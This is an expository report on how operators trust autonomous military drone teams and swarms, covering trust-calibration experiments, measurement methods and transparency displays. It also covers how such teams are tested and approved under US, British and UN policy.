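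People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers call the first mistake misuse and the second disuse.

### When to accept and when to override

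Suppose an operator who studies the photographs decides correctly whether a square is empty 85 per cent of the time, in any weather. The team's software is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather but only 70 per cent in fog. If 80 of 100 squares are clear and 20 are foggy, the expected number of correct decisions is:

| What the operator does | Clear squares (80) | Foggy squares (20) | Total |
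|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the team's answer | 76 | 14 | 90 |
| Always overrides it | 68 | 17 | 85 |
| Accepts in clear weather, overrides in fog | 76 | 17 | 93 |

The operator who always accepts trusts the team too much in fog, and the one who always overrides trusts it too little in clear weather. The operator who gets 93 right has calibrated trust, which means their trust matches how reliable the team is in the situation at hand.

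An operator needs more than a team's average reliability to judge when to trust it. The team is right 90 per cent of the time overall, so an operator who knew only that figure would have good reason to accept everything. But once fog covers more than 40 of the 100 squares, always accepting is worse than always overriding.

Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how much an operator's trust changes when the team's ability changes. It is low if the team's accuracy falls from 95 to 70 per cent and the operator's trust hardly falls. Specificity is how much an operator's trust varies between the team's functions and over time. An operator might reasonably trust the team to avoid collisions but not to recognise people, or trust it at noon but not after fog comes in.

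Trust may be slow to change after a bad start. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 people with little or no flying experience direct four simulated combat drones from an F-16 simulator. On each mission, a display rated how likely each of five contacts was to be a real target rather than a decoy, and later messages told participants whether they had judged each contact correctly. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout. Their trust averaged 3.82 on missions where at least the first three ratings on the display were accurate, and 2.37 where at least the first three were wrong. A change in accuracy after the third contact made no significant difference to trust.

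Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust. That is plausible, but missions with three good ratings followed by two bad ones also had more good ratings overall than missions with three bad ratings followed by two good ones, which could also explain the result. A cleaner test would give both missions the same number of good ratings and vary only the order. CAE, the training company that employs both researchers, funded the study.

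### Judging a group by one faulty member

An operator of several vehicles can trust each one according to its own record (component-specific trust) or form one opinion of the whole group (system-wide trust). Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight. Each gauge had an automatic aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into a single impression.

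*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the 2010 version of this work, which used two gauges and aids that were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable. One unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one, but it was half the system, so a low opinion of the whole was understandable. The effect persisted in later experiments with four gauges and with eight, where only one aid was unreliable. With eight gauges, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did.

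Rice and colleagues also found the effect in imagined situations, though these are weak evidence of what an operator would do in real ones. They asked 94 people online to picture a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. Compared with people who pictured an uneventful flight, they trusted other devices on the aircraft less, although they had no information about how reliable those devices were. A second survey of 120 people, about a rental car with a faulty fuel warning light, gave a similar result. The loss of trust was greater among people who said they felt more negative when automation fails, but age, gender and income did not predict it.

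#### Four drones, one of them faulty

*Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) reports an experiment for the US Air Force that came closer to real supervision. In it, 161 students supervised four simulated drones whose software labelled vehicles in photographs as friendly or enemy. Students could accept a label without looking at the photograph, or check the photograph for up to 2.5 seconds. For some students all four drones were always right, while for others one drone was right only 70 per cent of the time. In half the conditions, students also saw each drone's accuracy rate and received feedback after every answer.

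Students without this information trusted all four drones about equally and checked their labels about equally often, even when one was faulty. Those with the information rated the faulty drone lower, but their decisions under time pressure improved little.

Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, probably describe the same experiment. They emphasize instead that one inaccurate drone reduced trust in the accurate ones even when students had performance information. Both accounts can be right if the information helped students single out the faulty drone but did not fully restore their trust in the other three.

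#### When one fault is evidence about the rest

Operators are sometimes right to lose trust in the whole group when one aircraft makes mistakes. Suppose the four aircraft in the valley run the same software, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the latest update has a flaw affecting all four and a 5 per cent chance that A alone has a damaged camera. If A starts missing people and both faults would look the same, the two explanations are about equally likely. The chance that B has the software flaw has therefore risen from 5 to about 50 per cent, although B has made no mistakes. Testing B on photographs with known contents would help to show which fault is responsible.

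Distrusting the other three drones was an error in the laboratory because the experiment was designed so that they performed perfectly. In the field, the operator needs to find out whether a fault is in one vehicle or in something the vehicles share, such as software or a map. The operator can't tell which from a display that shows only "A: low accuracy".

#### Fighter pilots

The best challenge to the student experiments is a study by Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues, reported in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024). Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each supervised four drones from a cockpit simulator. In four of six scenarios, one drone made an error. The pilots' trust in the other three did not fall significantly, and giving the drones different names and capabilities made no clear difference.

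Experience may have helped the pilots judge each drone separately, but their task also made the faulty drone easier to identify. Mator and Piper explain in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* that this drone visibly lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. If the pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. The pilots were therefore more like Shaw's informed students, who also rated the drones differently from one another. Researchers would have to give pilots and students the same task to isolate the effect of experience.

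Thirteen people are too few to rule out a modest loss of trust. Lyons told Dolan that the findings need repeating with other groups, and recommended testing such theories on people other than students where possible.

### When the operator can't see who erred

In these experiments each drone had its own name or record, but members of a swarm influence one another, which makes faults harder to trace. A drone stuck hovering slows the rest of its flock, so an operator may see six slow drones and not know which one is broken.

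In an experiment in *Trust Repairing for Human-Swarm Cooperation in Dynamic Task Response* (2020), people judged whether faulty robots had affected a swarm. They were right only 55 per cent of the time in the first scenario, but 96 and 89 per cent in the next two, after the swarm had carried out more of its tasks. Early judgments of a swarm may therefore be little better than guesses. People's trust in the swarm recovered when software stopped a faulty robot from influencing the others.

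Even a swarm's overall performance can be hard to see. In *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots* (Nam, Li and colleagues, 2018), 20 people from two universities supervised 32 simulated robots searching for 100 hidden targets. In different trials, the participant steered the swarm, a search program steered it, or the two shared control. Participants rated their trust every 30 seconds on a scale from −10 to +10.

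| Who steered | Average trust | Targets found | Correlation of trust with current performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 5.1 | 74.3 | −0.08 |
| Both | 4.0 | 66.4 | −0.01 |
| Search program | 2.6 | 55.6 | 0.14 |

Nam and colleagues suggest that participants trusted the program least because they disliked having no control. But the program also found the fewest targets, so it may have deserved less trust. Participants' trust in the three arrangements followed the same order as how well each performed, but the swarm's performance at any given moment accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in trust (a correlation of 0.14).

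They seem to have looked at the swarm's shape and movement instead. In earlier work by the same group, trust was most strongly associated with how well the robots' headings lined up and how widely the robots had spread out. Nam, Walker and colleagues (2020), in *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms*, likewise found that people based decisions on a swarm's physical characteristics because its performance was hard to perceive. This is risky because an untidy formation may find a patrol that a neat one misses. A running count of squares searched and people found, shown next to the map, would give the operator something better to judge by.

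Visible damage can also reduce trust in a swarm that still works well. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) describes an online experiment in which people became less willing to rely on a swarm as more of its members degraded, even after the researchers accounted for how many targets it found. Participants also thought the swarm explored less efficiently. A swarm is supposed to tolerate losses, so an operator who recalls it whenever a few members fail gives up one of its main advantages. Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both the members' condition and the swarm's performance.

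### Why people miss the errors of a reliable team

A more reliable team can make its operator worse at catching mistakes. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 people supervised a swarm of unmanned aircraft that recommended whether to collect possible targets. When the recommendations were more reliable, participants accepted more of the correct ones but rejected fewer of the wrong ones. The swarm's reliability affected how much participants relied on it, at least partly by affecting how much they trusted it.

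The number of errors that get through may still fall. Suppose a team makes 100 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong, and the operator catches 20 of those, so ten errors get through. If a better team makes only five errors and the operator catches one, four get through. The better team is safer overall, but the operator catches 20 per cent of its errors instead of 67, so designers can't rely on that operator as a strong second safeguard. This matters most if the remaining errors are serious.

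### Questionnaires, behaviour and physiology

Researchers measure trust in three main ways.

| Method | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The attitude a person reports | What the person does, and changes between questions |
| Behaviour | Accepting, checking or overriding | The reason for the action |
| Physiology | Heart rate, eye movements and similar signals | Whether trust, effort or stress caused the change |

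#### What people report and what they do

Questionnaires are easy to administer and measure trust directly, but they may not predict how much operators rely on a system. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, an aviator managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was 70 or 90 per cent reliable. Neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their trust ratings after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. They also used it about equally at both levels of reliability.

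The type of task mattered more. The aviators chose to hand over resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. When their workload was high, they were also more likely to follow a prompt to switch on the automation. Using the automation improved their scores but did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because they kept watching it.

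This seems to contradict Hussein and colleagues, who found that trust did help to explain reliance. The tasks may account for the difference. Hussein's participants mainly had to accept or reject recommendations, so trust could easily influence their decisions, while the aviators had to divide their attention among four jobs. Seventeen people are also too few to rule out a moderate link between trust and use, and five minutes may be too short to notice the difference between 70 and 90 per cent reliability.

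The timing and wording of questionnaires also affect their results. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, trust ratings given during a mission had no significant link with performance, but ratings from a longer questionnaire afterwards did. By then, participants had received messages telling them how well they had done, so their success may have raised their trust as well as resulting from it. A single score for a team can also hide a low opinion of one member. *Trust Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (2020) describes a better format, in which 50 online volunteers named the robots they thought were faulty and gave separate trust ratings for the swarm and for particular robots.

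#### What an action can reveal

Behaviour is closer to what matters on a mission, but a simple acceptance rate can mislead. Suppose a team gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct. One operator accepts those 90 and rejects the ten wrong ones. Another accepts 80 of the correct ones and all ten wrong ones, and rejects the other ten correct ones. Both accept 90 per cent, but the first makes no mistakes and the second makes 20. Researchers therefore need to count correct and incorrect acceptances and rejections separately, which requires knowing the right answers.

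Operators may also intervene for reasons unrelated to distrust. Nam and colleagues treated short steering commands as corrections of the swarm's behaviour and long ones as orders to search somewhere better. Participants' trust was 4.8 when they made corrections and 5.1 during the rest of the time they steered. The researchers tested this small difference by treating more than a million moments from 20 people as separate observations, which greatly overstates its certainty.

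#### Heart rate and eye movements

Physiological measures could track trust continuously without interrupting the operator. DARPA's programme for AI dogfighting used eye tracking as one way to assess pilots' trust, according to Scielzo and Lin. But a pilot may keep looking at a display because they distrust the AI or because the display contains useful information. Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left these data out of their analysis of trust because they considered such measures better indicators of stress.

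In Scielzo and Lin's attempt, the metal shell of the simulator interfered with the wireless wrist sensors, and only the pilots' heart data were usable. Heart rate differed around the messages that told pilots whether they had been right, but the average difference was only about a fourteenth of the normal spread in the data. Good or bad news can also affect someone's heart rate without changing their trust. The signal is too weak for software to use in deciding when an operator trusts a team too much.

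### Students in place of soldiers

The three simulator studies with military flyers tested 44 in total: 13 fighter pilots, 17 Army aviators and 14 of the participants in Scielzo and Lin's experiment. Shaw's drone experiment alone had 161 students. Students are easier to recruit, and large groups make small effects easier to detect, but students have less experience and usually nothing to lose. By Lee and See's definition, trust requires vulnerability. A student who accepts a wrong label in a simulator is barely vulnerable, so that student's trust rating may be closer to a guess about accuracy.

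Experience doesn't have a simple effect, either. Pilots in Scielzo and Lin's study were more inclined to trust technology than the novices, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with the novices' 3.58. But the pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so age or experience could explain the gap. Among Ranes's aviators, flight hours did not predict task scores.

Measurements during field exercises are more realistic. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports trust data from crews who worked with unmanned vehicles during live-fire and tactical training at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. These soldiers had real vehicles and real safety risks to consider. But in such exercises researchers can't easily repeat the same fault for every crew or give a crew false information to see how it reacts.

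### Showing the team's reasoning

Designers can help operators to calibrate their trust by displaying more than the team's decision. Chen, a co-author of the US Army report *Humans and Autonomy*, and colleagues developed a model with three levels of information, here applied to a convoy escort:

1. **Goal and action:** "C will check the north road."
2. **Reasoning:** "The south road is shorter, but its bridge may be flooded."
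3. **Prediction and uncertainty:** "C should finish by 14:20. The latest photograph of the bridge is 40 minutes old."

An operator who sees only the first level can accept or reject the plan but has little basis for choosing. The third level reveals a specific weakness, so an operator who has just received a report that the bridge is dry can correct the plan without distrusting everything else the team does.

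Mercado and colleagues tested three levels of transparency in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016). Participants directed several kinds of unmanned vehicle using software that recommended a first-choice plan and a backup for each mission. This design tests whether operators' trust is calibrated, because if it is, they should take the first plan when it is better and the backup when it is not. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports user tests of two interfaces based on Chen's model, one for infantry with a ground robot and one for managing a mixed team of robotic vehicles. As the displays revealed more, people and software performed better together, and people's trust matched the software's abilities more closely.

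Transparency may also counter the tendency to miss a reliable team's errors. In a second experiment, with 32 people, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020) varied a swarm's reliability and transparency (*The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*). Participants who trusted the swarm more, for either reason, relied on it more and responded faster. But trust based on reliability was associated with rejecting fewer of the swarm's wrong recommendations, and trust based on transparency with rejecting more. Hussein and colleagues therefore consider transparency necessary when people are meant to share in decisions, especially if the swarm is very reliable.

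#### When more information doesn't help

Giving operators more information doesn't always help and can even do harm. In one experiment, access to the software's reasoning made people less complacent, but adding details that created ambiguity made them more complacent and worsened both their performance and the calibration of their trust. In a follow-up where people had more information about their surroundings, access to the reasoning made little difference to complacency. Information about accuracy was also only partly effective for Shaw's students, since it changed their ratings more than their decisions.

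Confidence scores are useful only if they are accurate. Of the contacts that software rates at 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should turn out to be real. On some missions, Scielzo and Lin deliberately showed participants misleading scores. Participants could check the combined score against the data from each drone, but they still identified fewer contacts correctly than on missions with reliable scores. An opponent or a software fault could produce similar errors, and a precise-looking percentage may make them more convincing.

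More information also takes longer to read, so an operator can supervise fewer vehicles. Designers could show the reasoning only when the plan is unusual or the uncertainty is high, but the software may miss some of the cases where the operator most needs to see it.

### Is trust the wrong goal?

Some researchers reject trust as a useful object of study, and Shaw cites a 2002 paper by Dekker and Woods as an example. One practical argument against making trust a goal is that people can come to trust a system more even if it hasn't improved. Lee and See cite research in which wording affected whether people accepted software. "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, and "Perhaps you should do this" to submissive ones. A developer could raise trust by changing a few words without fixing any errors.

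On this view, armed forces should measure a team's performance and write rules based on the results. If tests show that the team in the valley is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 70 per cent in fog, an operator who follows an order to override it in fog will get 93 of 100 squares right. Operators can follow the order whatever they feel about the software, and commanders can check whether they do. The statistical evidence needed for such rules is a separate problem.

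Defenders of trust reply that rules cover only the conditions testers foresaw. An operator may face thin mist, a dirty lens or two faults at once, and has to decide before anyone can run a test. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully and procedures can't cover the situation. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show that a good record in one task does not justify the same trust in another.

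The critics seem right that armed forces need correct reliance, meaning operators who accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Armed forces can measure this directly in exercises where the right answers are known. But the defenders seem right about the operator's position, and trust ratings are still useful for finding out why reliance goes wrong. If operators keep accepting wrong reports in fog, they may believe the reports, in which case better training might help. Or they may doubt the reports but have no time to check them, in which case they probably need fewer vehicles.

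## How a team is tested and approved for use

An order to override a team in fog is only as reliable as the tests it is based on. Testers can measure how often one camera recognises a person, but a team can fail even if every vehicle in it passes its own tests. Nobody can test more than a tiny share of the situations a large team may face. Armed forces therefore combine several methods, each of which covers part of the problem. In the United States, officials are under pressure to approve systems faster while the Pentagon's independent testing office shrinks. UN talks on autonomous weapons have not produced binding rules.

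### Why testing each vehicle is not enough

Suppose each of twenty vehicles can be in one of five states: working normally, low on battery, without radio, with a faulty sensor, or lost. Testers can check each vehicle separately in every state with 100 tests. But the team as a whole can be in 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, combinations of these states. At one test per second, trying them all would take about three million years.

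Most combinations of vehicle states don't need their own test. If a team has 20 interchangeable vehicles, each with five possible states, only the number of vehicles in each state matters, which leaves 10,626 cases. Testers can also choose missions so that every pair of vehicles goes through every combination of their states at least once, which takes fewer than a hundred missions. But vehicles aren't interchangeable if one of them relays everyone's messages, and missions chosen this way can miss a fault that only occurs when three vehicles are in particular states. The count of cases also leaves out the weather, the terrain and the opponent.

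Testers estimate the failure rate from a sample of missions. If the true rate is *p* and the missions are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 missions is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.01. After 300 missions without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the team fails in no more than about one mission in 100. To show a rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence, they would need about 3,000 missions without a failure, which takes 300 days at ten missions a day.

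Flying more vehicles adds little evidence if they tend to fail together. If *n* vehicles have outcomes with correlation *ρ*, they give as much evidence as

*n*ₑ = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent vehicles. For twenty vehicles and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 20/10.5, or about two. The formula assumes that all the vehicles have the same chance of failing, that every pair has the same correlation, and that testers want to estimate the average failure rate. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand vehicles would count as no more than two. Common-mode failures are one reason for a high correlation.

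Results from different missions can also be correlated. If the 300 missions took place ten a day on one range, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.5, they provide roughly as much evidence as 55 independent missions. The failure rate could then be about 5 per cent instead of 1. Testers learn more by changing the weather, terrain and operators between missions than by adding vehicles to each one.

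### From simulation to service

Simulation lets testers repeat a mission thousands of times and change one condition at a time. Lott and Honary used it this way to find that lost messages cut the most efficient task-list limit from twelve to two. But a simulator contains only the problems its programmers thought of. OFFSET's simulated vehicles could not block each other, which made the fleet look easier to manage than it was.

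Random simulations are also a poor way to find rare failures. If one in a million combinations of wind, delay and position causes a collision, 10,000 random runs have only about a 1 per cent chance of including one. A search program measures how close the vehicles came to failing in each run, then changes the conditions to bring them closer to failure. When it finds a failure, engineers can replay that exact case and fix the problem.

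A search that finds no exceptions to a rule is harder to interpret than one that finds some. Liu and colleagues generated 10,000 random networks, and none had a risk below the minimum they had derived. On its own, this shows with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 3 in 10,000 networks generated this way are exceptions, but an opponent would look for them deliberately.

A formal proof covers every case in which its assumptions hold. Choi and colleagues' proof that bidding ends without conflicts assumes a connected network. When Lott and Honary dropped half the messages, an asynchronous version of the bidding divided the targets properly in only 35 of 100 trials, because the proof did not apply to such a bad network. Proofs work best for narrow properties, such as a minimum distance between two vehicles. Nobody can prove that a team will always recognise a farmer, because no formula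 describes every way a farmer may look to a camera.

Staged field trials add real hardware and weather in steps. Testers might begin with one vehicle, continue with a few in an empty area, and then fly the whole team. They can then jam links, switch off the leader and stall one vehicle in front of another, as happened with two US Navy drone boats in 2025. Field trials expose mundane faults well, such as the hour and a half of network failures at OFFSET's last exercise. But they are expensive, so testers run few of them, and safety rules exclude the most dangerous situations. Testers should count a mission that needed an unplanned restart as a failure, because otherwise the results will overstate the system's reliability.

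Run-time assurance uses a simple monitor that takes over when the complex controller is about to break a safety limit. Engineers can check the monitor thoroughly even if they can't fully check a learned policy. The X-62A test jet used a related arrangement and flew dogfights without its safety pilot intervening, which is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if all 21 test flights had been perfect and used identical software, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 13 per cent.

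A monitor enforces only the limits that engineers wrote down, and it needs accurate sensor data. In a team, monitors can also conflict. If two aircraft get too close and both monitors order a climb, the aircraft stay on a collision course. Testers therefore have to test the monitors together.

Monitoring in service shows how a team performs with ordinary operators and a real opponent. Units can record near misses, interventions and every time a run-time monitor takes over, and a unit that flies ten missions a day reaches 300 in a month. But the first serious failure then happens on a real mission. Not every programme plans to collect this data. Of the officials from ten Pentagon AI projects surveyed by the audit office GAO, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't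 always followed, report shows* (2026). Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, so this sample can't show how common the gap is, but Pentagon guidelines have called for such monitoring since 2021.

### When the software changes overnight

Suppose the team with 300 successful missions receives new software. Those missions tested the old version, and how far the results apply to the new one depends on what changed. If engineers update the team every week and it flies ten missions a day, each version completes only 70 missions. However many years the team has been flying, a version that completes 70 missions without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 4 per cent.

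Engineers can reasonably reuse earlier test results when an update affects only a separate part, such as the colours on the operator's map. Reusing them is harder to justify for a learned policy, because retraining can change its behaviour in situations the engineers did not mean to affect. In a team, a small change in one vehicle also affects the others. If one vehicle now brakes half a second earlier, the vehicle following it needs to react earlier too. Engineers changed an average of nearly 5,000 lines of the X-62A aircraft's software per flight, so it would be a mistake to treat its 21 flights as tests of one system.

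A full field trial after every update would be too slow. Engineers can instead replay every past failure in simulation overnight, install the update in a few vehicles first, and test old and new versions together. They can also leave the run-time monitor unchanged. The existing evidence about the monitor then remains mostly valid, as long as the new software does not alter the data the monitor receives.

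The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's algorithms differ substantially from those already approved. Deciding which differences are substantial is difficult. A retrained team may run the same code but follow a different convention about which member checks which side of the road. Testers could run the approved and retrained versions through the same 1,000 simulated missions and count how often their decisions differ, which would be more informative than counting changed lines of code.

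Since September 2026, Pentagon software rules have required a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and developers to record which AI models they used to write or test software (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). These records would help investigators trace a fault, but they don't determine whether an updated team needs another trial.

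### Planning for a larger team

A trial with eight vehicles is weak evidence of how a team of twenty will perform. If every vehicle communicates with every other, the number of links rises from 28 to 190. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, in the *Australian Army Journal*, proposes five subjects for planners to work through before they enlarge a team. Its example is the Australian Army's hyper-teaming project, in which people work with air and ground robots on reconnaissance.

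- **Agency:** decide whether a swarm acts as one agent or as several with separate goals.
- **Goals:** define goals that are specific, have a deadline and are either achieved or not, and decide how to monitor them.
- **Information:** identify which information is critical to safety and how to check it in time.
- **Communication:** determine who needs to exchange information, and how to manage the exchange.
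- **Interdependencies:** map which members depend on each other and watch the critical points.

The first two steps matter because a team can fail even when most of its aircraft succeed. If each aircraft in the valley search is assigned to photograph its own four squares and C crashes, A, B and D can all succeed while some of C's squares remain unphotographed. Testers who scored each aircraft separately would record three successes out of four. If the aircraft are supposed to take over each other's work, the goal should be to photograph all sixteen squares by a set time, and testers should score the team on that.

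The framework's requirement for a yes-or-no result is less convincing. A team that photographs fifteen squares on time would get the same result as a team that photographs none, so testers should also record partial success. The article leaves out trust and ethics, gives no numerical safety thresholds and reports no trial in which teams planned this way did better. The framework is a sensible checklist for designing a test, but following it does not show that a larger team is safe.

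*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes looking for failures before anyone builds the system. "Left shifting" means moving tests and analysis earlier in a project. Engineers draw a diagram of what the person and the machine each observe, decide and do, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. For each point, they ask how the exchange could fail, adapt the answers to the application, and trace the causes and effects through the diagram.

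Six questions cover the machine's side:

- How often is its output acceptable?
- Do its errors follow a pattern?
- Does the same input always give the same output?
- Does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- Does it handle and report uncertainty?
- Does it get worse gradually, or suddenly, near the limits of what it was designed for?

For the human side, engineers ask whether people might use the output in ways its designers did not intend, or ignore it.

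The paper's example is an imaginary airport where software recommends a landing order. One possible failure is that the controller can't understand a recommendation in time. Larwood and colleagues trace this to unusual input data or a recommendation that keeps changing. They say the controller may then either start ignoring the software or accept its advice without understanding it. Asking the fourth question would also have revealed that a vehicle could turn back and forth between two tasks whenever a link fails and returns.

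This kind of analysis is cheap and can prevent expensive redesigns, but it lists possible failures without their probabilities. It also deals mainly with one person and one machine. A team of twenty vehicles that all communicate with each other has 190 links, so asking six questions about each link means 1,140 questions. Failures that involve three or more vehicles would still need separate attention. The paper offers no fixed method for tracing effects, on the grounds that the analysis is specific to each system.

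### The American standard of human judgment

The latest public version of the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 took effect on 25 January 2023. It allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the department's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, developers must also show that a weapon works under realistic conditions. Senior officials must review autonomous weapons unless an exemption applies.

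This standard does not require a person to approve each attack. An officer who sets an area, a time limit and a type of target for a team of twenty vehicles may have exercised appropriate judgment without seeing any of the targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out, when the 2012 version of the directive was in force, that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy. A Pentagon official has nevertheless told reporters that under the directive an operator has always been in the loop (NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Targeting guidance approved in April 2026 moves further away from human approval of each attack, since it foresees AI starting actions while people monitor it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

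It is unclear how much the senior review has restrained anyone. Officials can waive it for urgent military need, and as of 2019 no weapon had been required to go through it, Breaking Defense reported. In 2023 the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons it had reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The categories can also mislead. Some weapons that can technically act with full autonomy count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). New orders could remove that restriction without any change to the machine.

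On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). The deadline passed in early September, and by late that month the government had not published a new version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before. An annual review makes sense for fast-changing software, although many teams will receive dozens of updates between reviews.

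A Senate committee wants to put firmer requirements into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) explains that the committee's draft defence bill would require a way for operators to intervene or shut a system down, records of how the system selected targets, and a central collection of reports on failures and near misses. Collecting these reports centrally would be especially useful for teams, because a rare fault may appear only once in each unit and look like an isolated accident. The House version is less specific. In mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a final bill, and *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (Legal 500, 2026) called the bill's future uncertain.

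### Who does the testing

The Pentagon's main independent tester is the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which assesses whether weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. Liang reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against opponents who adapt. This is among the hardest and most expensive kinds of testing, and the office could not do it well with a third of its funding.

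The division that teaches Pentagon staff about responsible AI is also small. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but KJZZ reports that only three of the posts were filled in February 2026 and that GAO thought the rest were unlikely to be filled. Hegseth has created a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, in *Under new management*). Central management could give different services a common way to test mixed teams, but the manager would not be an independent judge of the systems because the job is to deliver them.

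Congress has required a standard way to assess the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a research institute. That should help buyers compare models, but it won't cover how several copies of a model behave as a team. A team can behave quite differently from a single copy, as the sepsis experiments showed.

### British practice and the UN talks

Since 2022, British policy has ruled out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American wording, this sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of vehicles per operator. A treaty also requires Britain to check whether a new weapon would be legal to use. In trials with eight aircraft, the British Army put soldiers in charge of the systems early. Australia's coalition partners use three different policy wordings, according to The Cove, an Australian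 Army website. A mixed allied team might therefore need separate approvals for the same software.

International law already requires forces using any of these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, which makes these duties harder to meet. Countries disagree about whether they also need a dedicated treaty.

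Countries took up this question in Geneva in November 2026, at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. On 21 November, they gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). The International Committee of the Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible.

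The instrument's content may matter as much as its legal status. On the last day of preparatory talks in September, American and Russian diplomats pushed through the removal of requirements that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review AI-chosen targets before a strike, according to a Washington Post investigation reported in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). Testers measure predictability and reliability, so without these words even a binding treaty might not oblige a government to produce any particular test evidence.

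### Field early or test first?

Supporters of fast fielding argue that people also die because of delays. Suppose trucks supply a front-line position ten times a day and one trip in 200 kills a driver. Cargo drones could replace the trucks now but would lose 5 per cent of their loads. Another year of testing might reduce the losses to 1 per cent, but about 18 drivers would die in the meantime. Soldiers who use the drones every day would also find faults that testers did not anticipate, and engineers could fix them within weeks. When he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, Hegseth argued that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

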